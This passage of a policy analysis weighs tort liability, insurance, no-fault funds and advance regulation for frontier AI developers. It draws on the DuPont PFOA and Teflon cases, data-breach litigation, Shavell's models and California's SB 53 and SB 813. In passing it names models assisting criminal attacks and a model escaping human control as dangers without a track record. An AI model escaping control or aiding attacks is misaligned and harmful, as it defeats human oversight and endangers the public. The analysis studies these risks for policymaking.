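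Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance of DuPont being held liable must have looked lower than 19 percent, because the case depended on several events that might not have happened. It began when a farmer's cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. His family happened to find a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's own lawyer had written frank emails without realising that the other side might obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. The claimants' lawyers then put $70 million of settlement money into a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to six diseases. If four such events were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time.

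This argument is suggestive, but any long chain of events looks improbable afterwards. DuPont's executives had to worry about every way the truth might come out, including many that never happened. People inside the company also called PFOA its "number one legal issue", which would be odd if they expected to escape liability. The documents contain no estimate of the chance of being caught, and according to the paper, they do not clearly show a conscious decision to harm anyone. The case does show that a rich company can know about a serious danger, expect large claims, and still decline a cheap precaution.

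The DuPont case also provides the evidence that Ramakrishnan's argument about investigation lacked. In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure to the chemical. The executives eventually refused, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer held workshops on what not to write down. When staff circulated a memo about the chemical in 1994, recipients had to return their numbered copies for shredding. Larger damages might have made DuPont pollute less, but they would also have given it more reason to hide what it knew. Shapira and Zingales therefore doubt that higher penalties alone would have solved the problem.

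Other chemical companies also kept quiet about risks, as DuPont had. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered companies reduced penalties if they disclosed risks they had previously failed to report. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

### Reputation and other penalties

A company that escapes damages may still lose customers or investors. Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott's *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993) measured how far share prices fell on news that a company might have committed fraud. Legal penalties and costs explained less than a tenth of the fall, and Karpoff and Lott attributed most of the rest to lost reputation. They could not observe reputation directly, so part of the fall may have come from investors realising that earlier profits depended on the fraud.

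Fraud often hurts the people a company does business with, and they can take their business elsewhere. Shapira and Zingales summarise later research finding that companies lose little reputation when they harm outsiders, as polluters do. Customers may be happy to keep buying a cheap product if the pollution from making it harms other people.

The delay also protected the people who ran DuPont. Of the 29 directors in 1984, 19 had died or retired by the time the national press took an interest in 2003, and reporters did not connect the other ten with PFOA. In 2015, shortly before it lost the first injury trial, DuPont moved the business that handled PFOA into a separate company, Chemours, and began referring reporters to it.

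Reputation is therefore likely to restrain AI developers more when a chatbot harms its own users, whose parents and employers can cancel subscriptions, than when a model helps a criminal attack strangers. A developer's employees may still hold it to account for such attacks, since some care about harm to outsiders and many could easily find work at a competitor.

In *What Works?* (2016), a systematic review, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues combined results from 58 studies of what deters corporate crime. They found no consistent effect from punishment alone. Combinations of measures, such as inspections along with advice and penalties, had better results. The underlying studies varied greatly in quality and in their definitions of an offence, and many concerned official sanctions rather than damages. The review is a reason not to expect much from any single penalty, but it doesn't show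 how a developer would respond to a billion-dollar tort claim.

### When liability discouraged useful products

DuPont responded very differently to another set of lawsuits over Teflon. It had sold small amounts of the material to Vitek, which used it in jaw implants. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt around 1990, patients sued DuPont. DuPont won almost all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on lawyers, far more than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

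In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after suppliers of implant materials faced a new risk of liability claims. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other devices, while the suppliers' patenting of the materials did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from most such claims.

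Patents are an imperfect measure, since a patent may cover anything from a trivial change to a life-saving device. Some of the missing implants might also have been unsafe. But one company's liability affected what others could invent, which supports Ramakrishnan's worry about benefits that developers do not capture.

DuPont responded differently in the two cases because far more profit depended on PFOA. Its executives thought that replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk, while the company earned almost nothing from each implant. It gave up the implant business and kept using PFOA, although PFOA did far more harm. If developers behave the same way, liability might push them out of small markets such as specialised medical advice before it changes how they train their main models.

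### Data breaches and cyber insurance

Cybersecurity resembles AI more closely than the chemical industry does. Software changes constantly, criminals cause much of the damage, and outsiders cannot easily see how careful a company has been. American companies have also faced lawsuits over data breaches for about two decades, and many are insured against them.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, argues that liability for data breaches has done little to improve security. Victims' claims are often weak. A customer whose details were stolen may not know which of several breaches led to a fraudulent loan, and some courts reject claims if nobody has misused the data yet. Equifax, a credit-reporting agency, left a known software flaw unrepaired in 2017 and exposed the data of about 147 million people. Its 2019 settlement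 was worth at least $575 million, or roughly $4 a person.

According to Schwarcz and Wolff, companies learned to manage lawsuits more than to prevent breaches. A company that discovers an intrusion often calls its lawyers first. The lawyers hire the technical investigators to try to keep the findings privileged, as Capital One's lawyers did, and may advise them not to write a full report. Even the company's own engineers may then lack a clear account of what went wrong.

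Insurers might have made up for these weaknesses by demanding better security, but for years they relied largely on questionnaires, partly because customers who disliked stricter checks could buy insurance from a competitor. Insurers also lacked good data on which precautions worked, and the habit of avoiding written reports made that worse. Many policies pay for lawyers, public relations and help for affected customers, which are useful after a breach but don't prevent one.

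After losses from ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) rose sharply around 2020, insurers raised prices, and many refused to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This probably improved security at many companies, which supports the case for insurance. But the insurers acted after frequent and expensive claims, which also showed them which precaution to require. Waiting for repeated harm would be an unacceptable way to learn which precautions work against engineered pathogens.

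Another answer is that breach litigation is evidence only about weak liability. Someone physically injured by a chatbot can claim far more than $4 and may have a transcript showing what happened. Trout's research also suggests that insurers inspect a few large customers more carefully than thousands of small ones, so an insurer of frontier developers might do better than cyber insurers have.

These answers are reasonable for injuries to chatbot users. They help less with intrusions by AI agents and with criminal misuse, where victims have much the same problems of tracing and proof as data breach victims. AI developers would probably have at least as strong an incentive to keep technical findings out of writing, because claimants in hundreds of cases might want their reports.

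### Which findings apply to frontier developers

Ramakrishnan notes that only a handful of companies dominate frontier AI. This should make them easier to watch than the makers of some 85,000 chemicals, since lawyers and reporters know where to look. It also means nobody will be able to repeat Akey and Appel's study for AI, because that study relied on thousands of companies that courts in different regions treated differently. If California doubled damages for AI injuries, the change would affect every leading developer, and researchers would have no similar group for comparison.

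Frontier developers are also worth far more than a small Texas driller. The drillers' response to compulsory insurance suggests that it could work for less wealthy developers, but the large oil companies hardly changed, and Alphabet is more like them. The *Bestfoods* evidence is more relevant to the largest companies if they put risky work in subsidiaries or invest in separate developers. Under a rule like the one in *Bestfoods*, an investor might be liable if it helped decide when a model was ready for release, but would not be if it stayed out of the decision. This would give investors a reason to give up their seats on safety boards.

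The short life of AI products weakens the comparison with DuPont. Families have sued OpenAI within months of a death, and a court might order payment a few years later. At a return of 20 percent a year, a judgment due in three years keeps 58 percent of its value, compared with less than 5 percent for DuPont's 2017 settlement. A delay as long as DuPont's is more likely when harm emerges slowly, such as effects on children's development that doctors recognise only when the children are adults. By then the company may have retired the model and lost the records of how it behaved.

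Hospitals and drillers had long histories of accidents when their liability changed. Managers knew roughly which mistakes led to claims, and insurers in Texas could set a driller's premiums according to its past conduct. AI developers are starting to build up a similar record for suicides and bad medical advice, so the hospital results are a fair guide to what damages might achieve for those harms. But developers have no record of an AI-assisted pandemic or a model escaping human control. Evidence of those dangers would probably appear first in a developer's own tests, just as DuPont's scientists knew about the dangers of PFOA decades before its neighbours did.

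## Combining liability with duties enforced before harm

DuPont had a legal duty to tell the US government what it knew about PFOA, but it paid no penalty for breaking it until 2005. If nobody checks whether companies obey a duty that applies before harm, that duty can fail as badly as the threat of damages. Governments have to decide when to rely on lawsuits, when to rely on rules that officials enforce in advance, and when to pay for both.

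### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Its companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the example of a man who cuts down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. Liability suits this accident well because officials know nothing about the tree, the man can probably pay for a garage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. It is a poor fit for many health and environmental risks, where the harm may exceed a company's assets and victims often cannot trace it to its source.

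For frontier AI, the tests give different answers for different harms.

| Test | A chatbot injures its user | A model helps cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer | The developer knows the model better, but officials may know more about the threat |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually | No, if the harm is large enough |
| Might it escape a lawsuit? | Less often if there is a chat log | Often, especially if criminals used downloaded weights |
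| Which system is cheaper to run? | Liability if claims are few | Regulation is cheap compared with the possible harm |

Developers know far more than officials about how their models behave, which favours liability. But Shavell also considers a case in which the regulator knows something that companies don't. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a terrorist group is looking for help with a pathogen but be unable to share the details. A developer that underestimates the danger will spend too little on safeguards, even if it expects to pay for all the harm.

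Developers can also be wrong about their own models. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. If ten developers have similar models, the one most confident in its model's safety will probably release first, and it may have made the biggest mistake. A rule requiring certain precautions would apply however confident the developer was.

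Shavell assumes in his model that companies know the risks they create. If liability discourages developers from running tests, as Ramakrishnan fears, they will know less about those risks, which weakens the case for liability.

Courts have a cost advantage over regulators because they examine a company's conduct only after something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012) argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that this makes negligence intrinsically cheaper to enforce and allows courts to examine each case in more detail. Suppose a thorough review of one developer's safety work costs $1 million. A regulator that reviews ten developers every year spends $10 million. If the ten developers together cause one harmful incident every five years, courts spend an average of $200,000 a year. But the regulator's $10 million a year is worth spending if it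 reduces the annual chance of a $200 billion disaster by at least one in 20,000.

### How rules and lawsuits can complement each other

A regulator usually has to write one rule for companies whose products carry different risks. In a version of the pharmacy example with two companies, each sells a medicine chatbot and can choose between the basic and full tests. A serious fault would cause $50 million of harm in the larger company's chatbot and $8 million in the smaller company's. Full tests are best for the larger company and basic tests for the smaller one, but the regulator cannot tell which is which. Both are strictly liable, and victims recover 60 percent of the time.

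| | Smaller company | Larger company | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No tests | Full tests | $2.30 million |
| Rule requiring basic tests, no liability | Basic tests | Basic tests | $2.92 million |
| Rule requiring full tests, no liability | Full tests | Full tests | $2.58 million |
| Rule requiring basic tests, plus liability | Basic tests | Full tests | **$2.12 million** |

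The combination is best because the rule makes the smaller company test at all, while the threat of damages leads the larger one to do more than the rule requires. Liability also lets the regulator set a less demanding rule.

If victims recovered only a quarter of the time, the larger company would stop at basic tests and the combination would cost $2.92 million. The regulator should then require full tests from both companies, even though this wastes money at the smaller one. Shavell gives a similar example in which people could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If nobody could sue, the best rule would require each person to spend about $86 on care. If each person has assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best rule requires only $70, because most people will spend more than that anyway. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance, the best rule again requires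 $86, and liability changes nobody's behaviour. A regulator concerned about an AI-assisted pandemic is in much the same position as in this last case, and should write its rules as if nobody could sue.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that companies escape lawsuits or run out of money. Their model focuses on the uncertainty about reasonable care that Calfee and Craswell described. When that uncertainty leads a company to take too little care, a minimum safety standard can correct the problem. They too find that this standard should be less strict than it would be without liability. The 1987 working-paper version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen uses genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty about the legal standard of care, and frontier AI is in a similar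 position now.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, call this result a conjecture and try to complete the argument for it. A minimum standard also does not correct a company's behavior when uncertainty makes it too cautious. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another argument for combining the systems when damages cannot fully compensate the victim, as after a death, and potential victims can change their exposure to the risk.

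### The dispute over tort law's role

Van der Merwe and colleagues think that governments forced to choose between regulation and tort law should probably choose regulation. They would rely on tort law until the United States has adequate rules, then use it to support those rules. Courts keep up with new precautions better than written rules do, and developers may find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency. The threat of damages also gives developers a reason to follow rules even when inspectors are unlikely to catch violations.

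Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim may take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Most cases settle, so judges may have few chances to explain what developers should do.

Weil would instead put tort law at the centre. He argues that regulators are good at making companies adopt proven safety practices but bad at making them look for new ones, which he expects strict liability to do. Nobody knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so officials cannot write rules that would ensure it, short of banning models above a certain capability. For the same reason, he thinks the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, is a poor model for AI. Engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so the law can rely heavily on safety rules there. With AI, he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest losses.

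To avoid waiting for courts, Weil would have legislatures set the liability rules in advance. Developers would also need insurance, with coverage that increased with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither convince an insurer to cover it nor raise enough money from investors to cover itself could not deploy its model. Weil admits that this is partly ex ante regulation. In practice, it resembles the licensing system that van der Merwe and colleagues mention as one form of regulation, except that an insurer decides instead of an official. The advantage is that the insurer loses money if it is wrong, though only up to the limit of its policy.

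Weil is right that officials cannot specify how to build a safe model, but they can require a developer to investigate a risk and show its findings to an independent expert. Weil also accepts some direct regulation. For example, he would consider security rules and government help because liability cannot give a developer the means to keep out a foreign government's hackers.

In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", Ramakrishnan argued that detailed regulation might be premature because AI safety was poorly understood and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In 2026, he writes that AI safety is still poorly understood but that such capabilities "are now emerging", citing Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system. He now considers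 it increasingly untenable to rely mainly on enforcement after harm, and thinks the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks under independent supervision.

The newspaper article is less of a reversal than its headline suggests. Four months earlier, Ramakrishnan had co-written the piece with van der Merwe and Anderljung that ranked regulation first, and he still prefers negligence to other kinds of tort liability. A critic could reply that officials may still write bad rules if AI safety is still poorly understood. Ramakrishnan's proposal partly avoids this problem because much of what it would require is investigation.

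Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, opposes most new duties on developers. It wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of AI development, mainly by enforcing existing laws against fraud, discrimination and other wrongs when someone uses AI to commit them. The firm has a financial interest in the outcome because it has invested in OpenAI and Character Technologies, two companies that families have sued.

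The firm's best argument is that compliance has fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. Rules that cost $5 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales, but less than 0.01% of the revenue of a developer with $70 billion. The argument is weaker against California's SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Punishing users is also a poor way to make developers careful, because prosecuting a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital gives the developer no reason to improve its safeguards.

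### Using a broken rule as evidence

Courts often let a claimant use the violation of a statutory safety duty as evidence of negligence, but only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English shipowner had ignored a law requiring pens for animals on board, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep into the sea. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the law was meant to prevent disease.

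SB 53 has a similar limitation because it addresses catastrophes. The family of one person harmed by a chatbot would probably struggle to use a violation as evidence. The survivors of an AI-assisted attack would have a better chance, particularly if the developer had left out a safeguard it promised in its framework.

Procedural duties are harder to use this way because breaking one often doesn't cause the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), an unlicensed chiropractor treated a woman who then became paralysed. New York's highest court held that his lack of a licence was not evidence that he had treated her carelessly. A developer that never published a safety framework could similarly argue that publishing one would not have changed how its model behaved. New York's legislature later made practising medicine without a licence evidence of negligence in such cases. Legislatures could do the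 same for missing safety frameworks or audits.

### Whether compliance should protect a developer

American courts normally accept compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more. A legislature can give compliance more weight. For nearly three decades, Michigan protected drug companies from most product liability claims over drugs that federal regulators had approved, unless the company had withheld or misrepresented required information. It repealed that protection in 2023. Texas courts must presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the federal safety standard for the risk that caused the injury, but the claimant can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate.

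For the two chatbot companies, combining rules with liability would lose its benefit if following the rules fully protected a company from lawsuits. The larger company would then have no financial reason to run full tests instead of the required basic ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this kind of protection could stop the industry's safety practices from improving while people are still learning what makes AI safe.

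The case for protecting companies from liability is strongest for useful models that they might otherwise keep off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts' mistakes make litigation unpredictable and discourage innovation. If innovation benefits society more than it benefits the company, it may be worth paying officials to set safety standards in advance and exempting companies that meet them from some or all liability. This could suit a chatbot that gives ordinary medical advice, if regulators know which tests it should pass.

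A defense based on compliance is only as good as the standard the developer has to meet. Most duties that states impose on frontier developers concern publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. If complying with those duties were a full defense, a company that published its plan and reported incidents could avoid paying damages for a careless release.

### Audited developers and California's SB 813

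A safe harbour (legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions) could depend on an independent audit instead of a government standard. Early drafts of California's SB 813 took this approach and would have given certified developers a defence against injury claims. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill. By January 2026, the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026).

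Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version of the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbour and no commission. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", but developers don't have to hire one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from the senator who wrote it, so a year may pass before any auditor can apply. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports.

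SB 813 affects injury claims through a single sentence. If a claimant alleges that an AI system caused harm, an auditor's examination of the system under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Developers will probably present an audit as evidence of care, but a claimant could use the same audit against a developer that ignored its findings. The law also does not create liability merely for failing to meet one of its standards.

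A developer therefore gets some benefit from a good audit, but not immunity. As with safety tests, a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to request an audit. Developers can also pay their own auditors, as long as the payment is at market rates and does not depend on the result. An auditor may still hesitate to criticise a developer it wants to work for again. The agency has to develop procedures for handling these conflicts of interest, and it can write rules for removing auditors that lose their independence.

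### When federal law replaces injury claims

Congress could protect developers more completely by pre-empting negligence claims. Whether a federal law blocks such claims depends largely on its wording, as two Supreme Court cases show. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during heart treatment. The Court rejected his claims because federal regulators had approved the catheter, and Congress had barred states from imposing different requirements on such devices. The Court counted the duties that ordinary injury claims enforce as state requirements. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm after an injection of an approved drug. Congress had not barred such claims over drugs, and the Court let her keep an award of about $6.7 million because the company could have strengthened its warning.

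A federal AI law that barred state "requirements" might therefore remove negligence claims even if it never mentioned them. In the catheter case, regulators had at least reviewed the device in detail before doctors could use it. If Congress pre-empted injury claims and required developers only to publish their plans, no official or jury would decide whether a model had been safe enough to release.

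### Extra damages for breaking procedural duties

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to use the threat of damages to encourage investigation. A developer that loses an injury case would pay more than compensation if it had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. It would also pay more if it had not regularly hired independent investigators, which could also make its executives personally liable after a catastrophe. A developer could also pay extra after a catastrophe if it had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used. The extra money could go to the claimant or, in the proposals on investigation and auditing, to the government.

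These proposals use lawsuits to enforce procedural duties. Under ordinary negligence law, a claimant who discovers that a developer had no independent auditor must still prove that an audit would have prevented her injury. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, she would only have to prove that the developer wrongfully injured her. Her lawyers would also have a financial reason to look for missing audits, so enforcement would not depend entirely on officials.

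The extra damages for concealment would have to be large. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has caused $10 million of harm to people who don't know what injured them. If it stays silent, the victims have a 20 percent chance of finding out and winning, so it expects to pay $2 million. Disclosure would raise that chance to 80 percent and the expected payment to $8 million. The extra damages would have to exceed $30 million for disclosure to be cheaper, because a silent developer would have only a 20 percent chance of paying them.

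Audits raise a similar difficulty. If independent auditors cost $2 million a year and the developer has a 5 percent chance each year of losing an injury case, the threat of extra damages would alone justify hiring them only if those damages exceeded $40 million, or $2 billion if the chance were 0.1 percent. A state could easily check whether a developer had hired an auditor, and a yearly fine of slightly more than $2 million would be enough if officials always imposed it.

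For rare disasters, then, a direct penalty for skipping the audit is far more practical than extra damages. Extra damages work better for common injuries, or where officials are unlikely to notice the breach but an injured person's lawyers might. Ramakrishnan thinks his proposals are worth exploring but cannot replace independent checks before anyone is hurt.

### Compensation without fault

A no-fault fund would pay injured people whether or not a developer had been careless. The United States created one for vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had led several manufacturers to leave the market. Someone who suffers a listed injury within a set time after vaccination usually doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the scheme. In return, the law greatly restricts lawsuits against manufacturers. In *Bruesewitz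 v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the law bars claims that a vaccine should have had a safer design.

An AI fund could help people who now have little chance of winning in court, such as a patient who cannot tell which company's model misled her doctor. A levy of 0.1 percent on a developer with $70 billion in revenue would raise $70 million a year, enough for 175 payments of $400,000. But a flat levy, like the oil spill fund's tax, would not reward careful developers. If the fund also replaced lawsuits, it would remove developers' existing financial incentive to prevent those injuries, as well as the information that comes out in discovery.

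The levy could instead rise with the number of injuries each developer caused, as workers' compensation premiums do for many large American employers. Someone would then have to decide whose model caused each injury, so the fund would face the problems of tracing and proof it was supposed to avoid.

A fund can also work alongside liability by paying the injured person first and then suing the developer to recover the money. The injured person would not have to wait years for a judgment or pay for experts, and the fund could combine hundreds of similar claims. A careless developer would still pay if the fund won. If the fund could not identify the developer, the injured person would keep the compensation, but no developer would have a stronger reason to be careful.
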